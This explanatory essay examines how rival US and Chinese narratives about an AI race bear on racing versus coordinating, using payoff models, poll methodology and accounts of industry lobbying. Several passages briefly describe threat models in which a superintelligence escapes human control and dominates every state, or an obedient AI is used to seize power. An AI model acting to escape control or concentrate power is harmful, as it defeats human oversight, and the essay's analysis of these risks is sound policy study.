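# How rival national narratives about AI shape the choice between racing and coordinating

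## The belief that AI is good only if our side gets it first

Many people who expect great things of artificial intelligence (AI) believe it will do good if their own country develops the most powerful systems first, and harm if a rival does. This conditional belief is usually part of a larger story, the race narrative, in which countries compete to develop the most powerful AI and the winner gains a lasting advantage. The countries in this story are nearly always the United States and China, and the more their leaders and citizens believe it, the harder it may be for the two governments to agree on limits.

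US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expressed an American version of this belief on X in 2026. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, he said the threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard". The nearest Chinese equivalent is President Xi Jinping's statement to the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI development should not be "a solo performance by a single country" (Xi, 2026, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*).

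Bessent wants one country to lead in AI, while Xi objects to any one country monopolizing it, which is also what one would expect from the leader of the country in second place. Xi's statement doesn't amount to a belief that AI will turn out well only if China gets it first, and it would be a mistake to attribute that belief to Chinese leaders or citizens just because some Americans believe the equivalent about the United States.

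### What the race is for

In most versions of this belief, the goal is to be first to get artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most intellectual tasks at least as well as people do. Some definitions are stricter, such as the one in *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), which requires AGI to match the most competent humans in every cognitive field. Because definitions differ, two people can agree on every fact about current systems and still disagree about how close AGI is. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at almost every intellectual task. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that it might be as far above us as we are above frogs or fieldmice.

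Loss of control means that people can no longer direct or stop an AI system, whichever country built it. This possibility is a problem for the belief that AI is good only if our side gets it first, because a country could win the race and still lose control of what it had built. In Rendall and colleagues' view, a state with superintelligence might come to dominate other states, but a superintelligence that escaped control might dominate all of them, including the winner.

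These terms do not have exact equivalents in Chinese. The usual Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", Transformer notes, which suggests a technology with many uses more than a finish line. "Controllable" AI, a stock phrase of Chinese policy, can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Xi's speech also called for measures to prevent "loss of control". In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies describes this as Xi's first known mention of that risk for AI specifically. She thinks it is still unclear whether Chinese leaders share the worries of AI safety researchers abroad.

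### The claims inside the belief

The conditional belief sounds like a single opinion, but it draws on several claims that people can accept or reject separately:

- AI will bring large benefits, such as faster growth and cures for diseases.
- Our country's leadership in AI is good for us. Someone can think so without fearing anybody, as people do about a strong car industry.
- The rival's leadership is a threat to us. In the strongest form of this claim, the rival would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals.
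- AI is dangerous whoever builds it. Loss of control is the main example.
- The rival can, or cannot, be trusted to keep an agreement.

Almost everyone in this debate agrees that AI has large benefits. The table assumes this and shows how the answers about threat, danger and trust combine.

| Is the rival's lead a threat? | Is AI dangerous whoever builds it? | Would the rival keep an agreement? | What this favours |
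|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Either | Developing AI for its uses, in no special hurry |
| Yes | No | Either | Usually racing, since haste seems to cost little |
| No | Yes | Either | Slowing down, alone if necessary |
| Yes | Yes | No | Racing, or an agreement that lets each side check the other |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Coordinating |

Neither distrust nor wanting to lead is enough to justify a race. A rival's cheating matters little if its lead would do us little harm. People who think leadership is good for their country have a reason to invest, but they have a reason to rush only if latecomers cannot share the benefits. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that there is no "GDP race", because no level of GDP ends the contest.

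Rendall and colleagues' account of the case for racing adds timing and the rival's intentions, which the table leaves out. In their reconstruction, advocates of racing assume that AGI is feasible soon, that whoever alone controls it gains a decisive strategic advantage, that it matters enormously who that is, and that another country is racing or soon will be. They define a country as racing when its AI policy is driven mainly by the wish to reach AGI before others. Such a country avoids rules that would slow its own developers and tries to slow its rival's. If any of the assumptions is false, the case for hurrying weakens. The assumption about the rival is the easiest to check, and Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence.

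People who all talk of winning the AI race are split over how soon AGI will arrive. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, described victory as a world that runs on American technology. On that view, it makes sense to sell American chips widely, even to China. Officials under President Biden feared that the first country to reach AGI would gain irreversible dominance, so they used export controls to keep advanced chips and chipmaking machines out of China. Transformer traces both policies to the same story of a race.

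The dangers of AI can also be a reason to move faster. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should build a healthy lead partly so that it could later use some of that lead to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues object that this assumes the U.S. government would use the lead that way and that China would not attack first as it fell behind. In *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, Xiao (2026), writing from Tsinghua University in Beijing, accepts that no major power wants to fall behind and that some of the dangers cross borders. Xiao concludes that the two governments should set up channels for reporting AI incidents and discuss safety testing together. Aschenbrenner and Xiao both take the dangers seriously, but they seem to differ in what they expect of the other country.

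### Publics, leaders and companies

"Americans believe" and "China thinks" are loose phrases, since citizens, governments and AI companies can each hold a different mixture of these claims.

Most citizens know the contest second-hand, and their answers to pollsters have no consequences for them. Leaders do face consequences for what they say, and they speak to several audiences at once, so their speeches are good evidence of what a government wants others to hear but weaker evidence of what it believes. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group, another contributor to DigiChina's forum, notes that as Chinese models approach the frontier, China's leaders have more reason to show foreign audiences that they share those audiences' concerns about safety. Lu leaves open whether the new emphasis on safety is strategic or opportunistic.

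Companies have a commercial interest in this debate. Nvidia, which makes the chips, calls export controls "misguided" and says America wins by sharing its technology. Anthropic, which uses such chips to build AI models, wants tighter controls. Both may be sincere, but a company's warning about China needs support from other sources. A company's most pressing rival may also be another company in the same country. Ó hÉigeartaigh argues in *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* that the firms racing to AGI are American. In China, company leaders have shown more interest in AGI than the state has, contrary to what the race narrative would suggest. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have spoken of pursuing AGI, while the government's AI+ Initiative, its main plan for spreading AI through the economy, does not mention it.

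Researchers at CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, searched more than 4,000 English-language articles from 2012 to 2019 for phrases about competition, such as "arms race" and "Sputnik moment". They sorted each use by whether it explained the world, urged a change or criticised the phrase itself. Most uses were explanatory. The Americans who most often used such phrases to urge action came from the technology sector, the Senate and the Department of Defense. The study covers three news outlets and ends before ChatGPT's release, and it records what people said in print, which may differ from what they believed.

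### Where the two countries stand

American companies make the most capable models, and their lead is a matter of months. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index, finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have been seven months behind on average and never closer than four. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4, a leading Chinese model, in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind (Digital Watch, *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*). CAISI also says the gap is widening, but The Decoder, which suspects the agency of a political agenda, points to independent measurements that show a roughly constant gap.

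Other reports make the race sound nearly level. According to Business Today (2026), Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 described the gap in model performance as "effectively closed", with the best American model 2.7% ahead in March. In October, the state newspaper's report *China narrowing AI gap with US* (China Daily, 2026) put the gap at around 3%. Much of the conflict with Epoch AI's figure probably comes from the different units. When models improve quickly, a lead of a few per cent in test scores can also be a lead of half a year.

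The Beijing company Moonshot AI intensified the dispute when it released Kimi K3 in July 2026. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that China had caught up, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. The model outscored Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 and trailed only the newest American releases. In *On Kimi K3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz guessed that it was at least four months behind the best American models overall, and more likely six. It was clearly behind at hacking. When British and American government evaluators had models attack a simulated company network in 32 steps, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached step 28.5, according to NIST, the US standards agency.

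The gap may grow again. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in data centres abroad. OpenAI and Anthropic have also made distillation harder, a shortcut in which developers train a model on the answers of another. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses its overseas computing power, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

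China does not have the best AI models, but someone who calls it "ahead" could be right on other measures, such as robots. According to the AI Index figures in CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S*, China leads in AI patents, publications and installed robots, while the United States leads in notable models and private investment. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, also counts dozens of strong Chinese developers against three American champions at the frontier.

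### How to read polls and experiments

Public opinion about which country leads in AI often differs from the actual ranking. In June 2026, 36% of Americans thought China was more advanced in developing AI and 12% thought the United States was, according to Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026). How much weight to give such figures depends on who was surveyed and which answers they could choose.

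Pew surveyed 3,488 members of a panel that it built to represent all US adults. With a random sample of that size, chance alone rarely moves a percentage by more than about two points. Opt-in samples consist of people who signed up to take surveys, often for a small payment. Pollsters can weight the answers to match the country's mix of ages and education, but they cannot fully correct for whatever made these people sign up, so the results can be wrong even when the sample is large enough to make random error small.

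Pew also let people say that they were not sure, and 33% did. A minority of all respondents named China, but excluding those who were unsure raises the share to 55%. Polls without a "don't know" option push such people to guess, and two polls on the same subject can differ by many points for this reason alone.

When a poll asks how important each goal is separately, respondents can call both American leadership and safety very important. Forced-choice questions make people pick between two policies, such as developing AI faster than China or testing it longer, and so show which they put first. But people who want some of both, or who think the choice is a false one, also have to pick, and small changes in how the pollster describes each option can change many of their answers.

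None of these questions shows what causes an opinion. To find out, researchers use survey experiments, in which they give randomly assigned groups different texts or questions. Suppose half the respondents read that China is catching up, the other half read nothing, and both then judge a proposed safety rule. Because the groups were assigned at random, researchers can attribute a large enough difference between them to the text. With 1,000 people in each group, a gap of less than about four percentage points could easily be due to chance. Even a solid result applies only to the text tested, and usually only to the few minutes after people read it. Years of headlines may have a larger effect, or may already have influenced both groups.

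In a conjoint experiment, people choose between proposals whose features vary at random. Two imaginary AI treaties might differ in who signs, whether inspectors may visit data centres and what happens to signatories that cheat. From thousands of choices, researchers can estimate how much each feature raises or lowers the chance that people pick a treaty, averaged over its other features. This suits a subject where questions of trust and danger arise together. But the average can mislead. If half the public loves inspections and half detests them, inspections would appear to make no difference.

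To test the conditional belief directly, researchers would have to ask people how good AI will be if their own country develops it first, and how good it will be if the rival does. People who hold the belief should expect AI to be good in the first case and harmful in the second. Comparing the two countries would require asking the same questions in both. Asking whether national leadership matters would not test the belief, because a person can say yes out of pride or concern for jobs and still expect AI to turn out fine whoever builds it.

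## How the same danger can favour racing or coordination

People cannot decide whether to race from the conditional belief alone. They also need to judge how likely a race is to end in catastrophe and how likely the rival is to hold back. A small model with invented numbers shows how these judgements combine, and why people who agree that AI is dangerous can draw opposite conclusions.

### A model with two countries

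Two countries each decide whether to race or hold back, without knowing what the other will do. Winning the race is worth 10 to a country, and a win for the rival is worth −10. If both hold back, AI arrives later, both share in it, and each gets 6. A catastrophe such as loss of control is worth −100 to each. A country that races alone wins unless there is a catastrophe. If both race, each has an even chance of winning.

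Suppose the danger of catastrophe is 2% if one country races and 5% if both do. A country that races alone then has a 98% chance of getting 10 and a 2% chance of getting −100, for an average of 7.8. The table gives the averages for the other outcomes and shows what happens when the danger rises to 10% and 15%.

| Outcome for one country | Danger 2% if one races, 5% if both do | Danger 10% if one races, 15% if both do |
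|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 6 | 6 |
| It races alone | 7.8 | −1 |
| Both race | −5 | −15 |
| It holds back alone | −11.8 | −19 |

When the danger is low, each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Racing yields 7.8 rather than 6 if the rival holds back, and −5 rather than −11.8 if the rival races. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries race and get −5 each, although they would get 6 each if both held back. Promises don't solve it, because even a country certain of its rival's restraint would gain by racing.

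When the danger is 10% and 15%, a country that expects its rival to hold back gets 6 by doing the same and −1 by racing. If it expects the rival to race, it gets −15 by racing and −19 by holding back. This is an assurance game, in which each side prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do so, and to race otherwise.

This situation is also called a stag hunt. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, takes the story from Rousseau. A group of hunters will all eat well if they trap a stag together, but if one of them runs off after a rabbit, the others get nothing. Every hunter prefers the stag, but one who suspects that somebody else will leave has a reason to leave first.

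At the higher danger, a country that holds back does better than if it raced by 7 if its rival also holds back (6 instead of −1), and worse by 4 if its rival races (−19 instead of −15). If q is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is better on average when 7q is greater than 4(1 − q), which means when q is above 4/11, or about 36%. So a country can do better on average by holding back even if it thinks its rival will probably race.

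With these values, racing against a restrained rival stops being worthwhile once the danger from a single racer passes about 3.6%. That figure depends on how bad a catastrophe would be and how good mutual restraint is. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, uses a similar model in which a joint pause is worth 0. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as victory is good, the game in that model stops being a prisoner's dilemma at a danger of 10%. If catastrophe is 99 times as bad, this happens at 1%. Two officials could therefore accept the same estimate of the danger and still disagree about whether they are in a prisoner's dilemma, because one imagines a terrible accident and the other imagines the end of humanity.

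In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) arrive at the same two games without assuming that a lone racer always wins. The winner gets A and the loser gets B. A country that holds back has a chance x of beating one that races. Racing alone therefore raises a country's chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − x, but it lowers both countries' payoffs by c. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c, and can sustain restraint if it is smaller. B is positive because the loser can still use the technology. A larger B weakens the incentive to race, even if the danger stays the same.

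The prize and the danger may also grow together. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that anyone who expects superintelligence to give a decisive military advantage should also expect a race to build it to increase the risks of great-power war, loss of control and damage to liberal democracy. If they are right, the usual reasons for racing put the United States in an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma.

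But people can believe in the prize and doubt the danger. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine" whose supporters expect that superintelligence will arrive soon and that its makers will stay in control of it. Supporters of the "extinction doctrine" expect much the same progress but think that control will fail. In the model, the two camps would differ mainly in how likely they think catastrophe is.

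### What fear of the rival changes

Now keep the danger at 10% and 15% and change only how bad it would be for the rival to win.

| Value of the rival's victory | Holding back while the rival races | Both race | How likely rival restraint must be for holding back to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | −28 | −19.25 | More than about 56% |
| −10 | −19 | −15 | More than about 36% |
| 0 | −10 | −10.75 | Any chance, even none |

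A country that regards the rival's victory as twice as bad needs to be 56% sure, instead of 36%, that the rival will hold back before it does so itself. A country that would not mind losing is better off holding back whatever the rival does, because joining the race would mostly add to the danger.

A rival that holds back cannot win, so the harm its victory would do doesn't affect the choice between 6 and −1. Two countries that fully trusted each other would therefore still hold back, as *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* also points out. But the more they fear each other's victory, the more trust they need. If the rival's victory were as bad as the catastrophe, at −100, each country would need to be about 87% sure that the other would hold back, and few governments could claim that much confidence in an adversary.

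At the lower danger levels of 2% and 5%, calming people's fears of the rival would not end the race. Even if each country valued the rival's victory at 0, racing alone would be worth 7.8, compared with 6 for mutual restraint, so each would still race for the prize.

Perceived danger, fear of the rival's victory and trust are therefore separate variables, and political speech often changes several of them at once. A politician who warns that AI could escape human control gives listeners a reason to want restraint. If the same speech describes the rival as ruthless, listeners trust the rival less and also need more trust before they will accept restraint.

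Jervis thinks the fear of being exploited drives distrust between states more than anything else. His example is an early version of the conditional belief. Americans who opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb thought their country was safe enough to survive a Soviet lead. Supporters replied that if the Russians got the bomb first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain". The two groups disagreed about how bad losing would be, which corresponds to moving up or down the table.

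Governments can try to reduce the harm they would suffer from a rival's lead. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend that the United States make its AI systems more resilient and prepare to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, rather than try to win the race or slow it. A country that could tolerate a rival's lead would have less reason to race. But Jervis warns that if a state makes itself safe by becoming much stronger than others, it can use that safety to exploit them, which gives them reason to arm.

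### How precautions turn into threats

In the model, trust is a fixed number, but in practice each country's behaviour affects how much the other trusts it. In a security dilemma, one state's steps to make itself safer make another feel less safe, and the other responds in kind. Before the First World War, Britain needed a strong navy to protect its shipping, but the same navy could seize German colonies and trade. When Germany built a fleet, Britain saw it as an offensive weapon. Jervis thinks that the British were partly right, since the German fleet was aimed at them, but that they often overlooked how their own navy looked to Germany.

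Export controls could work the same way. An American official may see them as a precaution, while a Chinese official may see them as an attempt to keep China weak and recommend a faster national chip programme. The American could then take that programme as proof that the controls were necessary.

According to Jervis, the security dilemma is milder when defence has the advantage over attack and when states can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. With AI, it is hard to tell whether a rival's investment is defensive or offensive because, as Rendall and colleagues point out in their article on AI races, AI could improve cybersecurity but is also a potent tool for breaking it.

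Whether firmness makes matters better or worse depends on the kind of rival a state faces. Jervis described two models in his 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*. In the spiral model, as *The Security Dilemma Revisited* summarises it, states that want only security can still drive each other into competition, because each frightens the other by arming to protect itself. In the deterrence model, one state is aggressive and takes its opponent's concessions as a sign of weakness. The usual example of a spiral is the road to war in 1914, and that of failed deterrence is the appeasement of Hitler. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare point out that both models explain war by misperception, since states adopt dangerous policies because they wrongly expect the other side to comply.

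In the worked model, racing makes the rival less likely to show restraint if the countries are in a spiral, while holding back may have the same effect if the rival is an aggressor. Much of the evidence fits both cases, because a rival that speeds up its AI programme could be ambitious or afraid. How it reacts when the other side slows down would be more informative, but a government that believes in the deterrence model will be reluctant to slow down to find out.

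Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry mainly about the spiral in which a country that races makes its rival more likely to conclude that it must race too. The belief that a race is inevitable can therefore bring one about. They take no position on what a country should do if its rival will race regardless. In the worked model, it should join in, but only because joining adds just five percentage points to the danger. If joining raised the danger from 10% to more than 19%, the country would do better to hold back and lose.

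Policymakers can also miss the chance of restraint by leaving it out of their analysis. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memorandum that favoured building a railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. It covered what would happen if Britain built, if Russia built, and if both did, but not what would happen if neither did. A version of the race narrative in which either America or China must win also leaves out the possibility that neither races.

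### Knowing how close the rival is

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, found that when teams are already racing, better information about their rivals can increase the danger rather than reduce it.

In their model, each team has a random level of skill and chooses a level of precautions between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus precautions builds AI first. The chance that its AI is safe equals its level of precautions. Enmity also ranges from 0, when a team doesn't care who succeeds, to 1, when it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

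Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1 and their skill varies between 0 and 2, so that it can matter twice as much as precautions. The formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give no risk of disaster if neither team knows anyone's skill, including its own. The risk is 33% if each team knows only its own skill, and 42% if both teams know both levels.

Close races are the dangerous ones. Teams with no information prepare for an average race, but a leader that knows a rival is right behind cuts its precautions until the rival would no longer gain by cutting further. With full information, the leader's level of precautions equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. A lead of 0.5 therefore gives a 50% chance of disaster when enmity is 1 and no chance when enmity is 0.5.

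When enmity is low and skill matters little, it can be safer for both teams to know both skill levels than for each to know only its own, although it is still safest for neither team to know either level. Adding more teams usually increases the risk, so Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging projects and building trust between them.

The United States and China cannot choose to stay ignorant of each other's progress in AI, because research groups and government agencies regularly publish estimates of the gap between them. According to this model, a report that China has nearly caught up gives American developers a reason to cut precautions, whether or not the report is correct. But the model does not include agreements, and countries also need information to check each other's compliance with those. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can make it harder to build trust.

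### Whether a lead buys time for safety

The formula for the leader's precautions also gives some support to a popular argument for racing. If a country takes more care the further ahead it is, people who worry about safety might want the more careful country to have a long lead.

Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* argues that a healthy American lead would allow extra work on alignment, which means getting AI to act as its makers intend. This work would take place during an intelligence explosion, when AI systems rapidly develop better AI systems. Amadori and colleagues note that he would offer China a deal once an American victory was clear. China would accept rules on safety and non-proliferation, and the United States would share AI's peaceful benefits and not interfere in China's affairs.

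Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed a similar "entente" strategy in *Machines of Loving Grace*, also in 2024. A coalition of democracies would secure a lead in AI and the military strength that came with it, and offer other countries a share of the benefits in return for their support. Amodei hoped the democracies could turn their lead into a "durable advantage". Both plans include cooperation with rivals, but only after the democracies are in the stronger position.

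Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that faster AI development could help safety research. Researchers need powerful systems to study, because findings about weak systems may not carry over to strong ones. Advanced AI might also do some of this research itself, in which case slowing AI development would slow alignment research too.

Still, they think that racing leaves less time for safety research, even though it is meant to provide more. If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next one replaces it. They also argue that a country can only use a lead to improve safety if it can stop development. Many safety tests are designed to show when a system has become too dangerous to develop further, and they are little use to a country that feels it has to carry on.

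A lead may also be less useful than Aschenbrenner and Amodei hope. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that being one generation ahead would be enough to dominate a rival, because the rival could steal the leading model or sabotage the data centres that run it. They put AI companies' cybersecurity in 2025 at level two or three on a five-level scale, where level five can withstand attacks from the best-resourced states. An intelligence explosion could widen the gap quickly, but it would also make loss of control more likely, and a country that lost control of its AI could not use its lead. Even if alignment succeeded, a small group could misuse an obedient AI to seize power, or people could gradually hand over decisions to AI systems until they no longer had much influence.

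If a country far ahead in the worked model could race with only a 2% danger of catastrophe instead of 10%, racing alone would be worth 7.8 again, more than mutual restraint. A government that believes a lead will make it safe would therefore again be tempted to race, however much it trusts its rival.

Rendall and colleagues group the dangers of a race under three risks. The most obvious is that the United States could lose, and the second is war. Governments under time pressure might hand more nuclear decisions to AI. AI capabilities are harder to count than missiles, so both sides could enter a crisis expecting to win. A government might also attack its rival's data centres if it feared the rival would gain a decisive strategic advantage. Rendall and colleagues have doubts about this last scenario, since both countries have nuclear weapons and leaders tend to dismiss superintelligence as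 science fiction. But they point out that the same disbelief may lead governments to underestimate the third risk, loss of control.

A race makes loss of control more likely by taking time and money away from safety research and by encouraging secrecy. Officials could accept a double-digit chance of losing control rather than fall behind. Rendall and colleagues quote Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who compare this likely attitude to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red".

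Nobody has observed what a country does with a commanding lead in AI, so this dispute rests more on argument than evidence. The case for a lead is strongest if a country can gain one without speeding up and can then be relied on to slow down. Slowing the rival with export controls would meet the first condition, but such steps also tend to worsen a security dilemma. On the second condition, Rendall and colleagues note that the Trump administration has said it is pursuing global AI dominance, and they judge that it has shown little concern for alignment.

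### Where the model fails

Companies, ministries and armed forces all influence a country's AI policy, and each has its own idea of winning. A reader commenting on *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* gives the example of a leader who expects superintelligence to cure ageing, and who might gain a great deal from getting it quickly even if the race is a bad bet for the country. Jervis stresses that today's leaders cannot bind their successors, so a government can trust the people it negotiates with and still worry about who comes next. When many actors can go ahead alone, the least cautious of them may decide the outcome for everyone.

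The two sides may also estimate the danger differently. Suppose one country puts it at 10% and 15%, while the other puts it at 2% and 5%. The optimistic country races whatever its rival does. The worried country expects this and races too, because a payoff of −15 is better than −19. It would also race if its rival were just as worried but it mistakenly thought the rival was optimistic. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the risks alike, and list this as a limitation of their analysis. Joint research or testing could therefore be useful even without a treaty, if it showed each government what the other fears.

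Countries could also share safety techniques, since none gains from its rival losing control. Rendall and colleagues compare this to the American decision to tell the Soviet Union about devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. In the worked model, though, if shared techniques lowered the danger from 10% and 15% to 2% and 5%, each country would lose 5 instead of 15 in a race, but the two would be back in a prisoner's dilemma and less able to avoid racing.

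Real governments also decide more than once, so each can punish the other's cheating later, and that threat can hold an agreement together even in a prisoner's dilemma. Abraham and colleagues point out that AGI would end the game. In their repeated version, restraint is easier to sustain when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and when slower development brings large benefits in the meantime. By that logic, an agreement would be easier to keep while both sides think AGI is far off. Root (2026) is more pessimistic in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. In Root's models, the United States and China sabotage each other, and repeated play makes the rivalry worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root adds the accumulating risks of misuse, misalignment and proliferation.

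Verification could turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game without any increase in the danger. Suppose each country has a 75% chance of discovering that the other has started to race, early enough to join in on equal terms. Even at the low danger of 2% and 5%, the average payoff for breaking an agreement then falls from 7.8 to −1.8, because three times out of four the country that breaks it ends up in a mutual race worth −5. Keeping the agreement is worth 6.

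That result depends on inspectors finding out in time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that large computing clusters are fairly easy to monitor and may remain necessary for frontier AI, though inspections could expose sensitive information. Rendall and colleagues are less hopeful about the long run because better algorithms are likely to let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. They also question whether states would accept the monitoring an agreement would need.

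## How American leaders and companies use the race with China

The more harm a country expects from its rival's victory, the more confident it must be in the rival's restraint before it holds back itself. Since 2017, American politicians, officials and company heads have warned about what a Chinese victory in AI would mean. They have used the warning to defend both chip controls and chip sales, and to ask for more military spending and less regulation. These arguments are easy to document, but it is much harder to show that they changed what governments did.

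### From China's 2017 plan to the AI Action Plan

The alarm began when China's State Council published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. In a sponsored article in The Atlantic, the defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS compared the coming contest to the space race, according to Transformer. The same year, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned US intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars of public money to keep up. One official later concluded that Altman was making a sales pitch.

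Other companies soon used the story too. Mark Zuckerberg testified to the Senate in 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over the misuse of Facebook users' data. He warned that the United States would fall behind Chinese competitors if it restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition. In 2019 the defence secretary, Mark Esper, pointed to China's ambitions when he urged technology companies to work with the military.

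The National Security Commission on AI, chaired by the former Google head Eric Schmidt, turned the alarm into policy proposals in its 2021 report. It called for more federal research money, five times as much Pentagon spending on AI, and closer ties between the Pentagon and commercial AI providers. It also called for tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. The Biden administration imposed broad controls on chips and chipmaking equipment in October 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT a month later. *Winning the Defining Contest* (Williams, 2025) dates the start of a new era in the rivalry to those months.

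After ChatGPT, three ideas spread among policymakers in Washington: AGI was close, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever got there first would dominate for good. Together they are the strongest form of the race narrative. By January 2025, Axios reporters were writing that every background conversation with Biden's senior officials "came back to China" (quoted in Amadori et al.).

Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025 and on his first day revoked Biden's executive order on AI, which had required companies to share safety test results with the government. DeepSeek released its R1 model the same day. David Sacks said R1 proved Trump was right to revoke the order, because it had held American companies back "without asking whether China would do the same". The day after Trump took office, Alexandr Wang, who ran the AI company Scale AI, bought a full-page ad in The Washington Post telling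 the president that America must win "the AI War".

The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens by describing AI as a race for "global dominance". It proposes to remove regulations, build data centres faster, discourage state AI laws and have the government, especially the Pentagon, buy more AI. An executive order in December weakened state rules further. In January 2026 Sacks said that 1,200 different state AI laws could lose America the race (Fortune, 2026).

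### Two meanings of winning

Biden's officials thought of winning as reaching AGI first, which would mean that every advanced chip China buys brings it closer to winning. Sacks thinks of winning as having the world run on American technology. By that standard, selling China a chip is a small American victory, while refusing to sell it gives a Chinese chipmaker a customer and China a reason to make its own chips.

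The case for export controls depends heavily on how soon AGI will arrive. *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, from the newsletter ChinAI, warns that the controls may speed up China's development of its own high-end chips and push supply chains out of reach of future controls. Those drawbacks matter more if AI takes a decade or longer to have its main effects. Suppose the controls held Chinese AI back until 2030 but left China with a strong chip industry and the United States with no leverage over it. People who expect AGI in 2028 would call the controls a success, while people who expect it in 2038 would call them a mistake, even if they agreed on what the controls had done.

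The evidence on how China adapted doesn't settle the matter either. According to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026), DeepSeek built V3 and R1 with Nvidia's H800, a chip made for the Chinese market to comply with earlier American rules. Supporters of controls can take this as proof that the early rules were too loose, and the government did tighten them in 2023 and 2024. Opponents can point out that the shortage pushed Chinese engineers to get more out of each chip. According to Phenomenal World (2025), Biden's restrictions were at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it. It also suggests that the policy changed partly because American technology companies were looking for growth abroad.

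In practice, the government has followed both definitions of winning. In December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, its second most powerful AI chip, to approved customers in China. A government convinced that AGI would soon decide the race would be unlikely to sell its rival the chips to build it. Yet in April 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced several export-control bills. Congress was also considering the Chip Security Act, which would make companies verify that their chips stay in authorised locations, according to Wired-GOV's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip*. The November 2026 rule on Chinese companies' use of American chips abroad also fits the older idea of winning.

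### Who promoted the race, and what they wanted

*When the Chips Are Down* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lu, Snell and Hashim, 2026) traces how the technology industry used the race with China to advance its policy agenda. Transformer's article, by one of the paper's authors, draws on newspaper advertisements, industry white papers and congressional testimony to pair what companies and investors said about China with the policies they were asking for. The table gives some of the article's examples.

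| Who | What they said about the race | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Palantir and Scale AI | Whoever puts AI into warfare fastest wins, or America's adversaries will own AI | A bigger Pentagon budget for AI |
| Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm | A Californian safety bill would let China take the lead | The bill's defeat |
| OpenAI | American-led AI must prevail over "autocratic" Chinese AI | Faster data-centre construction, more government use of AI and looser copyright rules for training data |
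| Anthropic | China could surpass America economically and militarily if it builds powerful AI first | Tighter chip controls |
| Nvidia | America wins by sharing its technology with the world | Looser chip controls |

The companies had a lot of money at stake. While they were calling for more military AI, Palantir won Pentagon contracts worth up to $10 billion and Scale AI won one worth $249 million. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the AI Action Plan and brought it into every proposal. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) reports that Anthropic and Google also wrote of competition with China or of a global contest in their comments. It argues that once policymakers treat AI leadership as a matter of national security, the case against regulation becomes almost irresistible.

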